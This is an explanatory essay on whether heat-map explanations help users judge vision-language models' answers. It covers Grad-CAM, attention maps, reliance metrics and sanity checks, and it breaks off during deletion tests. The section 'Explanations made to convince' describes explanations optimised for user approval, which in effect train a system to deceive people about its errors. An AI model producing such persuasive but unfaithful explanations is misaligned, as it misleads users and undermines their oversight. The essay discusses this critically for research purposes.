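# Do heat-map explanations help users rely correctly on deep learning systems?

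## Heat-maps, visual question answering and what correct reliance means

A heat-map explanation, also called a saliency map, is a coloured overlay on an image that marks the regions that counted most towards a neural network's output. *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (Ray, Cogswell and colleagues, 2021), a study of maps that warn of likely errors, gives an example. A model receives a photograph of a dump truck and the question "What kind of truck is this?" It answers "pickup", and the heat-map for that answer lies on the truck.

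A user who gets this answer has to decide whether to accept it. The map gives the user reason to accept it, because the colour covers the vehicle rather than the background, but the answer is wrong. A developer testing the model already knows this, because the test data contain the right answer, and wants to find out what went wrong. The map is some help with that, because the highlighted location seems fine, so the fault probably lies in how the model processed the truck, perhaps because of poor light or a likeness to other vehicles. User-facing explanations are for people who must accept or reject an output, while developer-facing explanations are for people who build or test the model and want to find and repair its faults.

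Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, the paper that introduced one of the standard heat-map methods, wrote that the purpose of explanations depends on how well the system performs. While a system is much weaker than people, explanations should help researchers find its failure modes. Once it is about as good as people, explanations should help users place appropriate trust in it. *Grad-CAM* put visual question answering in the weaker group and image classification in the stronger one. Ten years later, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, write that explanation methods for models with several kinds of input still target developers and are still rarely evaluated with the people who use the outputs.

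### How a model answers a question about a picture

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a free-form question about an image. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) proposed the task in this form and introduced a dataset of 204,721 photographs and 50,000 drawn scenes, with about 760,000 questions, each answered by ten people. An answer gets full marks if at least three of the ten people gave exactly that answer, and a third of a mark for each person if fewer did. "Tan" and "off-white" therefore count as different answers. Under this rule, people who saw the picture scored about 83 percent on the photographs.

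The intended users included visually impaired people and intelligence analysts. A colour overlay is little help to someone who cannot see the picture, so the user of a heat-map is a person who could in principle check the answer by eye, but lacks the knowledge to tell trucks apart or has too many pictures to go through.

The best model in that first paper has two channels. A convolutional network, which passes small filters across the image, turns the photograph into a list of 4,096 numbers. A second network encodes the question word by word into another list. Further layers convert each list to 1,024 numbers, multiply the two element by element, and use the product to score each of the 1,000 most common answers in the dataset. The model outputs the answer with the highest score, so VQA in this form is a classification problem, and "pickup" and "dump" are two of the possible answers.

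This model scored 57.75 percent on photographs, and the same design without the image channel scored 50.39 percent. Much of the score was therefore available from the wording of the questions. For example, "yellow" is a good answer to "What color is the banana?" whether or not the model has the photograph. A heat-map over the image leaves the question out, so viewers cannot tell from highlighting on the banana how much of the answer came from the image and how much from the question.

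Today's VQA systems are vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and produce text. An image encoder converts patches of the picture into vectors, and a language model processes these "visual tokens" together with the question's tokens to produce an answer. The imbalance between words and picture persists in this newer design. *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* (2025) reports that in leading VLMs, only a small fraction of the answer tokens' attention goes to the visual tokens, and that in the extreme case a model can describe the contents of an empty image.

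### Attention maps

Attention lets a model give some parts of its input more weight than others. An attention map is a heat-map made directly from those weights. The procedure is easiest to follow in an early VQA model built around attention, which Yang, He and colleagues (2015) presented in *Stacked Attention Networks for Image Question Answering*.

Their model divides a photograph of 448 by 448 pixels into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 regions and computes a vector for each region. It combines each region's vector with the question's vector to compute a weight for the region. The weights are positive and add up to one. The model then multiplies each region's vector by its weight, sums the results, adds the question's vector, and predicts the answer from the total. A region with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing to that total. The attention map is the grid of weights, enlarged to cover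 the photograph.

Yang and colleagues found that two rounds worked better than one. The second round uses the total from the first as its new query. For example, when asked what is sitting in the basket on a bicycle, the model spreads its weight over the bicycle, basket and dogs in the first round, then concentrates it on the dogs in the second.

Current VLMs are transformers, which have many sets of attention weights that could be drawn as a heat-map. Each layer contains several attention "heads", and each head computes its own weights between every pair of tokens. The model in the truck case has four layers of twelve heads and 115 tokens: 49 for a grid of 7 by 7 image regions, 36 for detected objects and 30 for words. To get one map, Ray and colleagues averaged the weights on the 49 regions over all tokens and all heads of the last layer. They describe this as common practice and say that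 layers and heads are chosen by visual inspection.

An attention map depends on which layers and heads it is drawn from. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, plotted the attention of VLMs layer by layer and found it almost uniform over the image in the first layer and tightly concentrated in the deeper ones. *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads* (2025) found that a handful of heads account for most of the model's ability to locate the object that the text names. Whoever displays an attention map from such a model has chosen one of many possible maps, and the user sees only that one.

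### Grad-CAM, step by step

Grad-CAM works on the feature maps inside a convolutional network and does not need attention weights. A feature map is a grid of numbers, and each number is high if the network has detected some pattern in the corresponding part of the image. Selvaraju and colleagues use the last convolutional layer because its maps capture object parts and larger patterns and still keep their positions.

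One first picks an answer c and takes its score y(c), before the model converts scores into probabilities. The next step is a gradient: for every cell of every feature map, how much would y(c) change if the value in that cell rose slightly? The average of these gradients over all Z cells of feature map A(k) is the weight of that map for that answer:

α(k, c) = (1/Z) · Σ ∂y(c) / ∂A(k, i, j), with the sum over all cells (i, j).

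A positive weight means that, on average, more of this pattern would raise the score of the answer, and a negative weight means that it would lower it. The method then adds up the feature maps, each multiplied by its weight, and replaces every negative total with zero:

heat-map for c = max(0, Σ α(k, c) · A(k)), with the sum over all feature maps k.

A toy network has two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells. The first map has a weight of 0.5, the average of its four cells' gradients, which could be 0.8, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The second has a weight of −0.2.

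| Cell | First map | Second map | 0.5 × first | −0.2 × second | Sum | Heat-map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Top right | 0 | 3 | 0 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The overlay would colour the bottom right quarter strongly and the top left quarter half as strongly. The top right quarter would stay blank, although it holds more evidence against the answer than the top left holds for it. Selvaraju and colleagues drop negative values deliberately. They argue that regions with negative values probably belong to other categories, and that maps that keep them locate the object less well. This is a sensible choice for finding objects, but the part that Grad-CAM discards by default may be more useful to someone deciding whether to doubt an answer. The same paper describes a variant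 that reverses the sign of the gradient to mark the regions that count against the answer.

Real maps are almost as coarse as the toy example. In the original paper's networks, the grid has 14 by 14 cells, and the smooth contours on the screen come from enlarging it.

### Where, but not why or whether rightly

A Grad-CAM map locates the image features that raised the score of one particular answer. It does not show why those features raised the score or whether they should have.

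Because the method starts from a chosen answer, it can produce a map for any answer the model can give. Selvaraju and colleagues show this with a fire hydrant that has a red body and a yellow cap. For the question about its colour, the map for "red" covers the lower red part, the map for "yellow" covers the cap, and the map for "yellow and red" covers the whole hydrant. They present this as a strength, and it is one for someone studying the model. But a user normally sees only the map for the answer the model gave, which shows whatever support the network had for that answer.

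The colour also doesn't measure confidence. In another demonstration, the same researchers imperceptibly altered a photograph of a dog and a cat until the network assigned a probability above 0.9999 to "airliner" and almost none to either animal. The Grad-CAM maps for "dog" and "cat" still highlighted the dog and the cat.

As in the truck case, current models can attend to the right place and still give the wrong answer. Liu and colleagues used a dataset in which people had marked the region containing the evidence for each answer. In the deeper layers of models from several VLM families, the marked region received more attention than the rest of the image, whether the answer was right or wrong. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) describes the same pattern in Qwen2.5-VL, where heat-maps highlight a dog's legs or the details of a car logo, but the answers about them are often still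 wrong.

A model can also attend to the right object and still answer wrongly. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined 100 failures by an older model, LLaVA-1.5, on a test of whether an object is present. In about 15 percent of them, attention sat in one tight patch on the right object, for instance on a chair, while the model answered "No" to "Is there a chair?" About 22 percent of correct answers came with scattered attention, mostly for questions such as "Is this a rainy day?", where no single region holds the evidence. A user who took a compact, well-placed patch as a sign of a right answer would misjudge answers in both groups. The percentages are rough because the sample is small and comes from one model.

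The location a heat-map highlights can still be a clue. *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads* reports a case where a VLM failed to pick out the third banana from the right, and the map from one of the heads that locate objects covered both the third and the fourth. Someone who knows that the model chose wrongly can use this map to form a hypothesis about how it went wrong.

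### Trust, reliance and discrimination

Whether heat-maps "increase trust" and whether they help people use a model well are separate questions. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, treat trust as an attitude, a person's expectation that a system will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Reliance is the action a person takes in accepting the output or not. Experimenters usually measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance by counting decisions.

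Users' attitudes towards a system often match their reliance on it, but not always. A nurse may distrust a piece of software and follow it anyway because no other guidance is available. *Trust Us*, a paper that tries to reconcile the common definitions, proposes that people weigh their attitude towards a system against the risk they perceive, and only then form an intention to rely on it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies with objective measures of reliance and argue that trust scores cannot replace such measures.

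Appropriate reliance means accepting the outputs that are right and rejecting those that are wrong. A user who accepts a wrong output over-relies on the model, and a user who rejects a right one under-relies on it. Lee and See call the corresponding failures with automation misuse and disuse. Discrimination combines both errors into one figure by subtracting the share of wrong outputs that a user accepts from the share of right outputs that the user accepts. A perfect user scores 100 points, and a user who accepts everything, rejects everything or tosses a coin scores zero.

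In a made-up example, a model answers 100 questions, 70 of them correctly, and users judge the answers first without heat-maps and then with them.

| | Without heat-map | With heat-map |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust, on a scale of 1 to 7 | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| Right answers accepted, of 70 | 42 (60%) | 56 (80%) |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 30 | 12 (40%) | 18 (60%) |
| Discrimination | 20 points | 20 points |
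| Correct decisions, of 100 | 60 | 68 |

Trust and reliance both rose, but the users became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, since they accepted 20 percentage points more of each. Correct decisions still rose from 60 to 68 (last row), because the model was right on most questions and the users accepted its answers more often. Had the model been right on only 30 of the 100 questions, the same change in behaviour would have reduced correct decisions from 60 to 52. An experiment that reports only trust, or only the accuracy of the final decisions, cannot distinguish better judgement from greater willingness to agree.

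Mishra and colleagues observed such a shift in an experiment with 240 people who judged used-car prices with the help of an AI system. The display showed separate assessments based on the photographs and the specifications, rather than a heat-map. The researchers built the cases so that the system was right 75 percent of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed, so agreement was not a sign of correctness. Participants who saw the assessments agree followed the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. Visible disagreement did not change their decisions.

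Some researchers define over-reliance more narrowly. A person who accepts a wrong answer may have believed it beforehand, in which case the model did not mislead them. To exclude such cases, experimenters ask for the person's answer, show the model's, and then ask again. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance only when the first answer was right, the advice was wrong, and the person switched. This isolates the influence of the advice, but it requires everyone to commit to an answer before seeing the model's, which users outside the laboratory seldom do. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists further measures, including how far people shift a numerical estimate towards the advice. Results from experiments with different measures are therefore not directly comparable, even when they are all reported as "reliance".

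### Faithfulness and plausibility

A heat-map's faithfulness, or how far it reflects what the model computed, is easy to confuse with its plausibility, or how convincing it looks to a person. Selvaraju and colleagues point out that a completely faithful explanation of a deep network would be a full description of the network, which nobody could take in. Every usable heat-map is therefore a simplification and is faithful only to some degree.

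A map can be plausible without being faithful. Most photographs have their subject near the middle, so a blob of colour in the centre of every picture would often look like a reasonable explanation, even though it doesn't depend on the model at all. Ray and colleagues built such a map to check their own measure. The truck map is plausible, and it may also be faithful if the model did derive "pickup" from the pixels of the truck, but that would not protect the user from the wrong answer. To improve discrimination, a map has to look different when the model is wrong, in a way that a person can notice without knowing the right answer.

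Faithful maps can also look absurd. Suppose a model has learned to recognise dump trucks by the gravel around them. The gravel is a spurious cue, a feature that occurs with the right answer in the training data but is not a reason for it. A faithful map would highlight the gravel, which might lead a user to reject a correct answer but would show a developer the fault in the model.

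## The argument that an explanation tells users which outputs to trust

A faithful map can lead a user to reject a right answer, as the gravel around the dump truck might, so showing maps to users needs a justification. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) gave one in *Why Should I Trust You?*, using the example of a doctor. A model predicts that a patient has flu, and the doctor sees a few weighted symptoms beside the prediction. Sneezing and headache count towards flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. The doctor doesn't know how the model works or what the diagnosis is yet, but she knows which symptoms matter. She therefore has a reason to accept the prediction if the list fits what she knows, and to reject it if the model has relied on something irrelevant.

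The same paper introduced LIME, a method for explaining single predictions of any classifier. For a photograph, LIME divides the picture into patches of similar pixels, greys out random combinations of them, and records the model's output for each altered picture. It then fits a weighted sum of the patches to these outputs, counting pictures close to the original more heavily. The patches with the largest positive weights are the explanation. Shown on screen, they amount to a heat-map. The doctor's argument applies to this heat-map too, because a user who knows what matters in a picture can see whether the model used it.

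Selvaraju and colleagues write that deep networks fail without warning and leave the user with an incoherent output. A heat map that looked wrong whenever the answer was wrong would warn the user. *Challenges for Transparency* (Weller, 2017) lists eight motives for making a system transparent, several of which concern users. One is to give users a general sense of what the system does, so that they can predict its behaviour in new circumstances. Another is to let a user see why the system reached a particular decision, such as a refusal of credit, so that the user can check and challenge it.

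An accuracy figure can't tell users which outputs to trust, because a published accuracy of 70 percent applies equally to every answer. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, points out that people may care about which examples a model gets right as well as how many. If the model errs only where people err too, they lose nothing on average by handing over control. If it errs on cases that people would get right, supervision helps, provided the supervisor can find those cases. A heat-map changes from answer to answer, so users might be able to identify the bad answers by combining it with knowledge of the subject that the model may lack.

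### Three premises

The argument needs three things to be true:

1. Maps for right answers look different from maps for wrong answers.
2. Users can see the difference without knowing the right answer.
3. Users act on what they see, and accept or reject accordingly.

Even the texts that make this argument give some reason to doubt that the maps for right and wrong outputs differ. The doctor's list would look much the same if the patient had a cold, since colds also cause sneezing and headaches. Selvaraju and colleagues count it as a merit of Grad-CAM that it shows how "seemingly unreasonable predictions have reasonable explanations". That helps researchers, but it is a problem for users, who are most likely to accept a wrong answer when its map looks reasonable.

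To see a difference, users have to compare the map with something, and they have little except their own idea of what is relevant in the image. Weller warns against judging explanations by that standard, using the example of a classifier that labels a photograph "beagle" and a second algorithm that cuts out the part of the picture responsible for the label. Whether the cut-out should include the dog's legs depends on the classifier. A map that misses the legs may mean that the model did not use them, that it did not need them, or that the explanation method failed to pick them up.

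### How different the maps have to be

Suppose a model is right 70 percent of the time, and users class each map as relevant or irrelevant to the question. In one scenario the map looks relevant for 80 percent of right answers and 78 percent of wrong ones. In another, the figures are 80 and 40 percent. The user accepts exactly those answers whose maps look relevant. Per 1,000 answers, this gives:

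| | Relevant for 80% of right, 78% of wrong | Relevant for 80% of right, 40% of wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 700 | 560 | 560 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 300 | 234 | 120 |
| Chance that an answer is right if its map looks relevant | 70.5% | 82.4% |
| Chance that an answer is right if its map looks irrelevant | 68.0% | 43.8% |
| Discrimination | 2 points | 40 points |
| Correct decisions, of 1,000 | 626 | 740 |
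| Correct decisions if the user accepts everything | 700 | 700 |

If 80 percent of right answers and 78 percent of wrong answers have relevant maps, an answer with a relevant map is only half a percentage point more likely to be right than the average answer. A user who follows the maps makes 62.6 percent correct decisions, compared with 70 percent for a user who ignores them and accepts every answer. Following the maps does harm because answers with irrelevant maps are still right 68 percent of the time, so rejecting them is usually a mistake. If only 40 percent of wrong answers have relevant maps, most answers with irrelevant maps are wrong, and following the maps leads to 74 percent correct decisions. These percentages are invented, but researchers have measured real ones for visual question answering.

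Bayes' rule in its odds form shows why a relevant-looking map can mean so little:

odds of a right answer given a relevant map = odds beforehand × (share of right answers with a relevant map ÷ share of wrong answers with a relevant map).

Before users see a map, the odds that an answer is right are 70 to 30. The ratio is 80 ÷ 78, or about 1.03, in the first scenario and 2 in the second. Good maps for right answers don't help users decide which outputs to trust if the maps for wrong answers look equally good. Demonstrations that show only well-placed maps for right answers therefore can't establish this ratio.

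Let p be the share of answers that are right, a the share of right answers with a relevant map, and b the share of wrong answers with one. Accepting only answers with relevant maps beats accepting everything only if (1 − p)(1 − b) is greater than p(1 − a), meaning the user must reject more wrong answers than right ones. For p = 0.7 and a = 0.8, b has to be below about 53 percent. If the model is right 90 percent of the time and a is still 0.8, no value of b is low enough. Even if every wrong answer had an irrelevant map, the user would reject 180 right answers per 1,000 to catch 100 wrong ones. Selvaraju and colleagues expected explanations to become useful to users once models were good, but a better model leaves fewer wrong answers to catch, so fewer right answers can be rejected for odd-looking maps before the user would do better to accept everything.

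This calculation treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If accepting a wrong answer is three times as bad as rejecting a right one, we can count three penalty points for the first and one for the second. Accepting everything from the 70 percent model then gives 900 points per 1,000 answers, and rejecting everything gives 700. Following the 80 and 40 percent maps gives 500, which is better than either. Following the 80 and 78 percent maps gives 842, so the user would do better to reject every answer.

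Misreading the maps can remove this benefit. If users misread one map in five, taking a relevant map for an irrelevant one or the reverse, then in the favourable scenario they would judge the map relevant for 68 percent of right answers and 44 percent of wrong ones. Discrimination would fall from 40 points to 24, and correct decisions from 74 percent to 64.4, below the 70 percent users would get by accepting every answer. Users who read the maps correctly but follow them only half the time, accepting every answer otherwise, would still make 72 percent of decisions correctly.

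### Why developers need less

A developer can look at many maps together instead of judging each answer from its own map. Suppose a model has learned a spurious cue that is visible in 10 percent of its maps. Someone who looks at one randomly chosen map has a 10 percent chance of seeing the cue, but someone who looks at 50 has a 99.5 percent chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.9⁵⁰). The developer can also use the true labels to find the wrong answers and look at those first. After noticing a suspicious pattern, the developer can remove the suspected cue from some pictures and run the model again.

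Ribeiro and colleagues report a real case of this kind in a text classifier, which they trained to sort newsgroup messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It classified 94 percent of the test messages correctly. The explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those were about atheism. If 22 percent of messages contain the word, a random sample of ten has about a 92 percent chance of including it, so a developer who reads ten explanations has a good chance of seeing it. The test score did not reveal the fault because the test messages had the same headers.

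Ribeiro and colleagues retell a similar case from medicine, in which the patient's identification number predicted the diagnosis in both the training and the validation data. A developer who saw the number listed as a reason would know at once that something had gone wrong. They distinguish trusting a prediction from trusting a model, and offer a single explanation for judging a prediction and a selection of representative explanations for judging a model. Their two examples of faults support the use of explanations to judge a model much better than their use to judge a prediction. A message classified by the word "Posting" probably was about atheism, at least in that dataset, so a user who rejected the classification because the reason was silly would usually have been wrong. They also tested LIME with people who had to choose between classifiers and repair them.

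The argument from many maps has limits too. A cue that shows in only 1 percent of maps has about a 39 percent chance of appearing in a sample of 50, and a developer would need 299 maps for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. The developer also has to recognise the fault, and the map has to be faithful enough to show it. A user who works with the same model every day also sees many maps and may learn how it tends to behave. But users often don't find out which answers were wrong, and without that they can't learn which maps to distrust.

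### Who asks what of a heat-map

*Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) gives a more general account of why the same map can suit one person and not another. Zednik, a philosopher, borrows four questions from David Marr's theory of explanation in cognitive science: what a system does, why it does it, how it does it, and where in the hardware it happens. People in different roles ask different ones. Operators, who enter the inputs and receive the outputs, mostly ask what the system does. Executors, who make decisions based on the outputs, and examiners, who audit the system, ask why. Creators, who build and maintain it, ask how and where.

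Heat-maps show in fine detail what the system does, by marking which parts of the input the output depends on. Operators can use them to trace mistakes. For example, if a loan system gives an absurd risk score, a badly formatted date of birth with a high weight is a more likely cause than a misspelled surname with a low one. Creators can use them to decide what to change, such as dropping pixels at the edge of the image that never matter, but they usually need other techniques to find out how to make a change inside the network. Operators can trace a mistake this way only after someone has noticed it, so they are using the map as developers do, to locate a known error.

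Executors come closest to the user who must accept or reject an output. Zednik thinks a map can show them why the system did what it did if the highlighted parts look like something recognisable. When a network reads a handwritten 2 and the highlighted pixels form a 2, the map shows that the network gave its output because the image depicts a 2. If a network is meant to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones and the map highlights the clouds instead, the map shows that the network learned to recognise the weather on the days when the photographs were taken. Zednik calls the tank story probably apocryphal, but an officer who saw clouds highlighted would still have good reason to stop using the system.

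The officer would have learned something about the system, though, but little about the tank in front of him. If enemy tanks still turned up under cloudy skies, the output would still be right. In the truck case, the map gives a reassuring explanation for an output that is wrong. Zednik also notes that learning methods pick up subtle and complex regularities that people can't recognise or name. When an output depends on such regularities, a heat-map shows an executor a set of pixels but no reason for the output.

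### Trust caused by the wrong thing

Lipton objects that researchers appeal to trust in papers on interpretability without defining it. If trust is confidence that a model performs well, a good accuracy figure is enough and explanations serve no purpose. If trust is feeling at ease with a model one understands, an explanation can produce it without any practical benefit. Lipton asks anyone who offers after-the-fact explanations to state a clear objective and give evidence that the explanations achieve it. He also warns that a saliency map describes a model's behaviour only around one input, and that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map.

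*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) offers a more precise definition. It argues that trust in a model's correctness is usefully understood as the user having access to the patterns that distinguish the model's correct cases from its incorrect ones. Its example is a model that is right half the time, no better than a coin toss, but reliably better on some kinds of input than on others. If such a model is right on 90 percent of one half of the cases and 10 percent of the other, a user who learns this from an explanation can accept the first half and reject the second, and 90 percent of those decisions will be correct. This is the most favourable form of the argument for users, and it depends on an explanation that exposes the pattern.

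They call trust warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it, and unwarranted if something else does. For example, users may trust a model because its interface is polished. Even if the model is good, because the company that could afford the interface could also afford a good model, the trust is unwarranted, since it would stay the same if the model got worse. One can test this by measuring users' trust, then damaging the model, improving it or replacing it with one that is always right, and measuring again. Trust that rises or falls with the model's quality is warranted. To test heat-maps, one would keep the display the same and make the model worse. If users still accepted as many answers as before, their trust would be unwarranted, as with the polished interface.

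Jacovi and colleagues add two conditions that matter for heat-maps. First, an explanation creates warranted trust only if the user understands the model's true reasoning and that reasoning matches what the user already believes good reasoning looks like. A layperson with no idea how to tell trucks apart has no such belief, so even a simple heat-map cannot give that person grounds for trust. Second, trust requires risk, as in Lee and See's definition, and a user who is already sure of the answer faces none. Many questions about everyday photographs are easy to answer by looking at the picture, so we may learn little from experiments that use them about reliance on a model that the user needs.

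A well-known psychology experiment, which Weller retells as a warning, shows how easily the form of an explanation can win trust. Researchers asked to jump the queue at a busy library copying machine to make a few copies. When they gave no reason, 60 percent of people let them in. That rose to 94 percent when they said they were in a rush, and to 93 percent when they said they had to make copies, which explains nothing. The favour was small, and people may examine a reason more closely when a diagnosis depends on it. But the experiment makes it plausible that a heat-map raises acceptance of a system's output just by being there.

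Weller separates the audience of an explanation from its beneficiary. One of his eight motives for giving explanations is to make users comfortable enough to keep using a system. In that case the user is the audience, but the company that deploys the system benefits. Such an explanation can be true and still mislead, because the company may have picked it from many true ones. Weller considers the motives of checking and debugging broadly beneficial if the explanations are faithful and leave out nothing important.

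### Explanations made to convince

The danger grows if someone optimises explanations for users' approval. Critch and Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda on extreme risks from AI, discusses systems that explain image classifications in sentences. These systems may produce rationalisations unrelated to how the classifier reached its decision. Critch and Krueger write that explanations should inform people, never appease or convince them. Developers who optimise explanations merely to convince are in effect training the system to deceive people when it has made a mistake.

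An informative explanation tends to convince users when the model is right but would expose the error when the model is wrong, so training that rewards only acceptance favours explanations that hide errors. Maps for wrong answers then look as relevant as maps for right ones. In the earlier example, if 95 percent of the maps in each group look relevant, seeing a relevant map leaves the chance of a right answer at 70 percent, and users accept almost every answer.

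Lipton makes the same point about explanations optimised to satisfy subjective demands, and adds that it can happen unintentionally. He compares it to admissions officers who attribute their decisions to virtues such as "leadership" when the decisions are really based on race or gender. Heat-maps may have a mild form of this problem even though nobody trains them to persuade. Ray and colleagues reported that researchers choose the layers and heads for an attention map by visual inspection. Anyone who keeps the settings that produce the most sensible-looking maps is selecting for plausibility, whether the system's answers are right or wrong.

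One remedy is to reward explanations that improve users' judgement rather than ones that users like. Critch and Krueger want researchers to find out which features of explanations people instinctively prefer and which improve their judgement, and they note that people tend to prefer simple explanations. They also propose that systems report calibrated confidence, so that about 90 percent of the statements given a probability of about 90 percent are true. With a calibrated probability, users can see directly how likely an answer is to be right and don't have to infer it from the look of a heat map.

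### Checking the answer instead of the model

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, claim that an explanation helps someone make a decision to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer, and they think most researchers in this area expect the wrong thing of explanations. In their main example, a system reports that there is a way through a maze, which the user could only confirm by solving the maze. If the system also draws the path, the user can follow it and see in seconds whether it crosses a wall. This check works whether or not the path reflects how the system reached its answer. Fok and Weld therefore consider faithfulness largely irrelevant for a single decision, while Weller makes it a condition of any good explanation. The disagreement is about what the user is supposed to judge, since a user needs to see the model's real reasoning to judge that reasoning,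 but not to check the answer.

Explanations that show which features influenced a model seldom permit such a check, and Fok and Weld give two reasons why these explanations often fail even to expose errors. First, the model may be wrong for a credible reason. For example, a film review praises the special effects at length but ends by calling the film terrible. The system classifies the review as positive and highlights the praise, which looks convincing. Second, the model may be right for a bad reason, as in the gravel case. The user may then reject a correct answer, and even a user who doesn't has to solve the problem from scratch.

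Discrimination doesn't capture this last drawback. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, using a system that is right 10 percent of the time and whose explanations let them tell exactly when. Alone, Avery is right 80 percent of the time and Blake 50 percent. With the system they reach 82 and 55 percent. Both rely on it perfectly, but their results differ widely because they must still find the right answer themselves after rejecting a wrong one. Fok and Weld therefore prefer complementary performance as the standard, meaning that person and system together do better than either alone. They also object to judging reliance by outcomes, since it is sensible to follow a system that is right 99.999 percent of the time even when it happens to be wrong. That objection is reasonable for single cases, but over many cases discrimination still shows whether users have any way to tell good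 answers from bad.

Fok and Weld tabulate 29 results from earlier studies as evidence. In 21, including two with heat-maps for image classification, the explanation did not let the person verify the system's output, and the person and system together did not outperform the better of the two alone. In five, the explanation did allow verification, and together they did outperform the better of the two. This match between verification and performance is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fok and Weld decided themselves which explanations allow verification, and the outcomes had already been published.

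The remaining three results are the obvious counter-examples, since the user and system together did better than either alone even though the explanations didn't let users check the answers. Fok and Weld reply that in these studies, the two also did better together when users saw only the system's answers and confidence scores, so the explanations may have added nothing. They concede that an explanation can sometimes give users reason to doubt an answer they can't verify, as when a system diagnoses lung cancer but highlights a speck outside the lung. Some studies found that explanations helped when errors were this blatant. Similarly, maps that look relevant for 80 percent of right answers and 40 percent of wrong ones would improve decisions, even though no single map proves whether an answer is right.

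Heat-maps can also help users check some answers, as a path drawn through a maze does. If a model answers "yes" to "Is there a chair?" about a cluttered room and the map highlights one corner, the user can look there for a chair. This saves the user from searching the whole room, even if the map doesn't reflect what the network computed. But an empty corner doesn't prove that the room has no chair, just as a path that runs into a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no way out. If the model answers "no", there is no single place the user can check. Heat-maps don't help in the truck example either, because the user can find the truck without one and needs to know what distinguishes a pickup from a dump truck.

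## Tests without people: whether the maps reflect the model

Developers looking for faults and users trying to judge a model's reasoning both need heat-maps that depend on the model. Researchers can check this dependence by computation alone, changing the network or the picture and recording what happens to the map or the answer.

### Randomising the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether a map changes when the network loses what it has learned. They took Inception v3, a convolutional network that recognises objects in photographs, and replaced its weights with random numbers, one block of layers at a time, starting at the output. After 17 steps, they had replaced all the learned weights. At each step, they recomputed the map for the same photograph and compared it with the original map.

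Plain gradient maps, which mark the pixels where a small change would alter the score most, changed a great deal. Grad-CAM maps also changed. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network, produced almost the same map no matter how much of the network was randomized. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map to get finer detail, failed in the same way.

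Two other methods, integrated gradients and gradient times input, multiply gradients by pixel values, and a picture multiplied by noise still looks like the picture. In their maps for a photograph of a junco, the bird's shape was still visible after several blocks of the model had been randomized, although the pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original map.

In another test, Adebayo and colleagues trained the same kind of network on shuffled labels until it got more than 95 percent of the training examples right. Such a network has memorised its examples and does no better than chance on new ones. For a handwritten zero, Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit. The researchers also ran an edge detector, a standard image filter that uses no model, and its output was strikingly similar to some of the heat-maps. An outline of the right object looks like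 a reason for the answer even when no network produced the outline.

Passing the test shows only that the map depends on the weights in some way, so even a method that displayed the weights as coloured noise would pass. The result can also depend on how one compares the maps. On a measure of structural similarity, the Grad-CAM maps from Inception v3 stayed close to their originals, as did the maps from the two methods that failed. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) points out that the numerical measures and the visual impression sometimes disagreed in these experiments.

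*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes some of the failures. If a picture contains a single object, the maps for a trained and an untrained network may both highlight it because there is nothing else to highlight. The researchers therefore made pictures with several objects, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided Backpropagation now passed, as plain gradients did. Its maps highlighted the object that determined the label and differed from those of a random network. The researchers agree that a map that doesn't depend on the model is useless for debugging, but they see no reason in these tests to prefer plain gradients to Guided Backpropagation.

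### Deleting what the map highlights

Deletion tests change the picture and leave the network alone. The tester masks the most strongly highlighted parts first, then the next strongest, and records the model's confidence in its original answer. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall quickly. Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy (2026), in *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy*, write the deletion score as the area under the resulting curve:

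deletion score = ∫ f(I without its top share k, T) dk, for k from 0 to 1,

where f is the model's confidence, I the image and T the question. A low score is good. Suppose a model starts with a confidence of 0.9, and this falls to 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 as the tester masks 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of the picture in the order of the map. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 0.275. If masking in random order gives 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 instead, the area is 0.55, so the map has found parts that matter more to the model than parts chosen at random. An insertion test runs the other way, adding the highlighted parts to a blank or blurred picture, and a high score is good.

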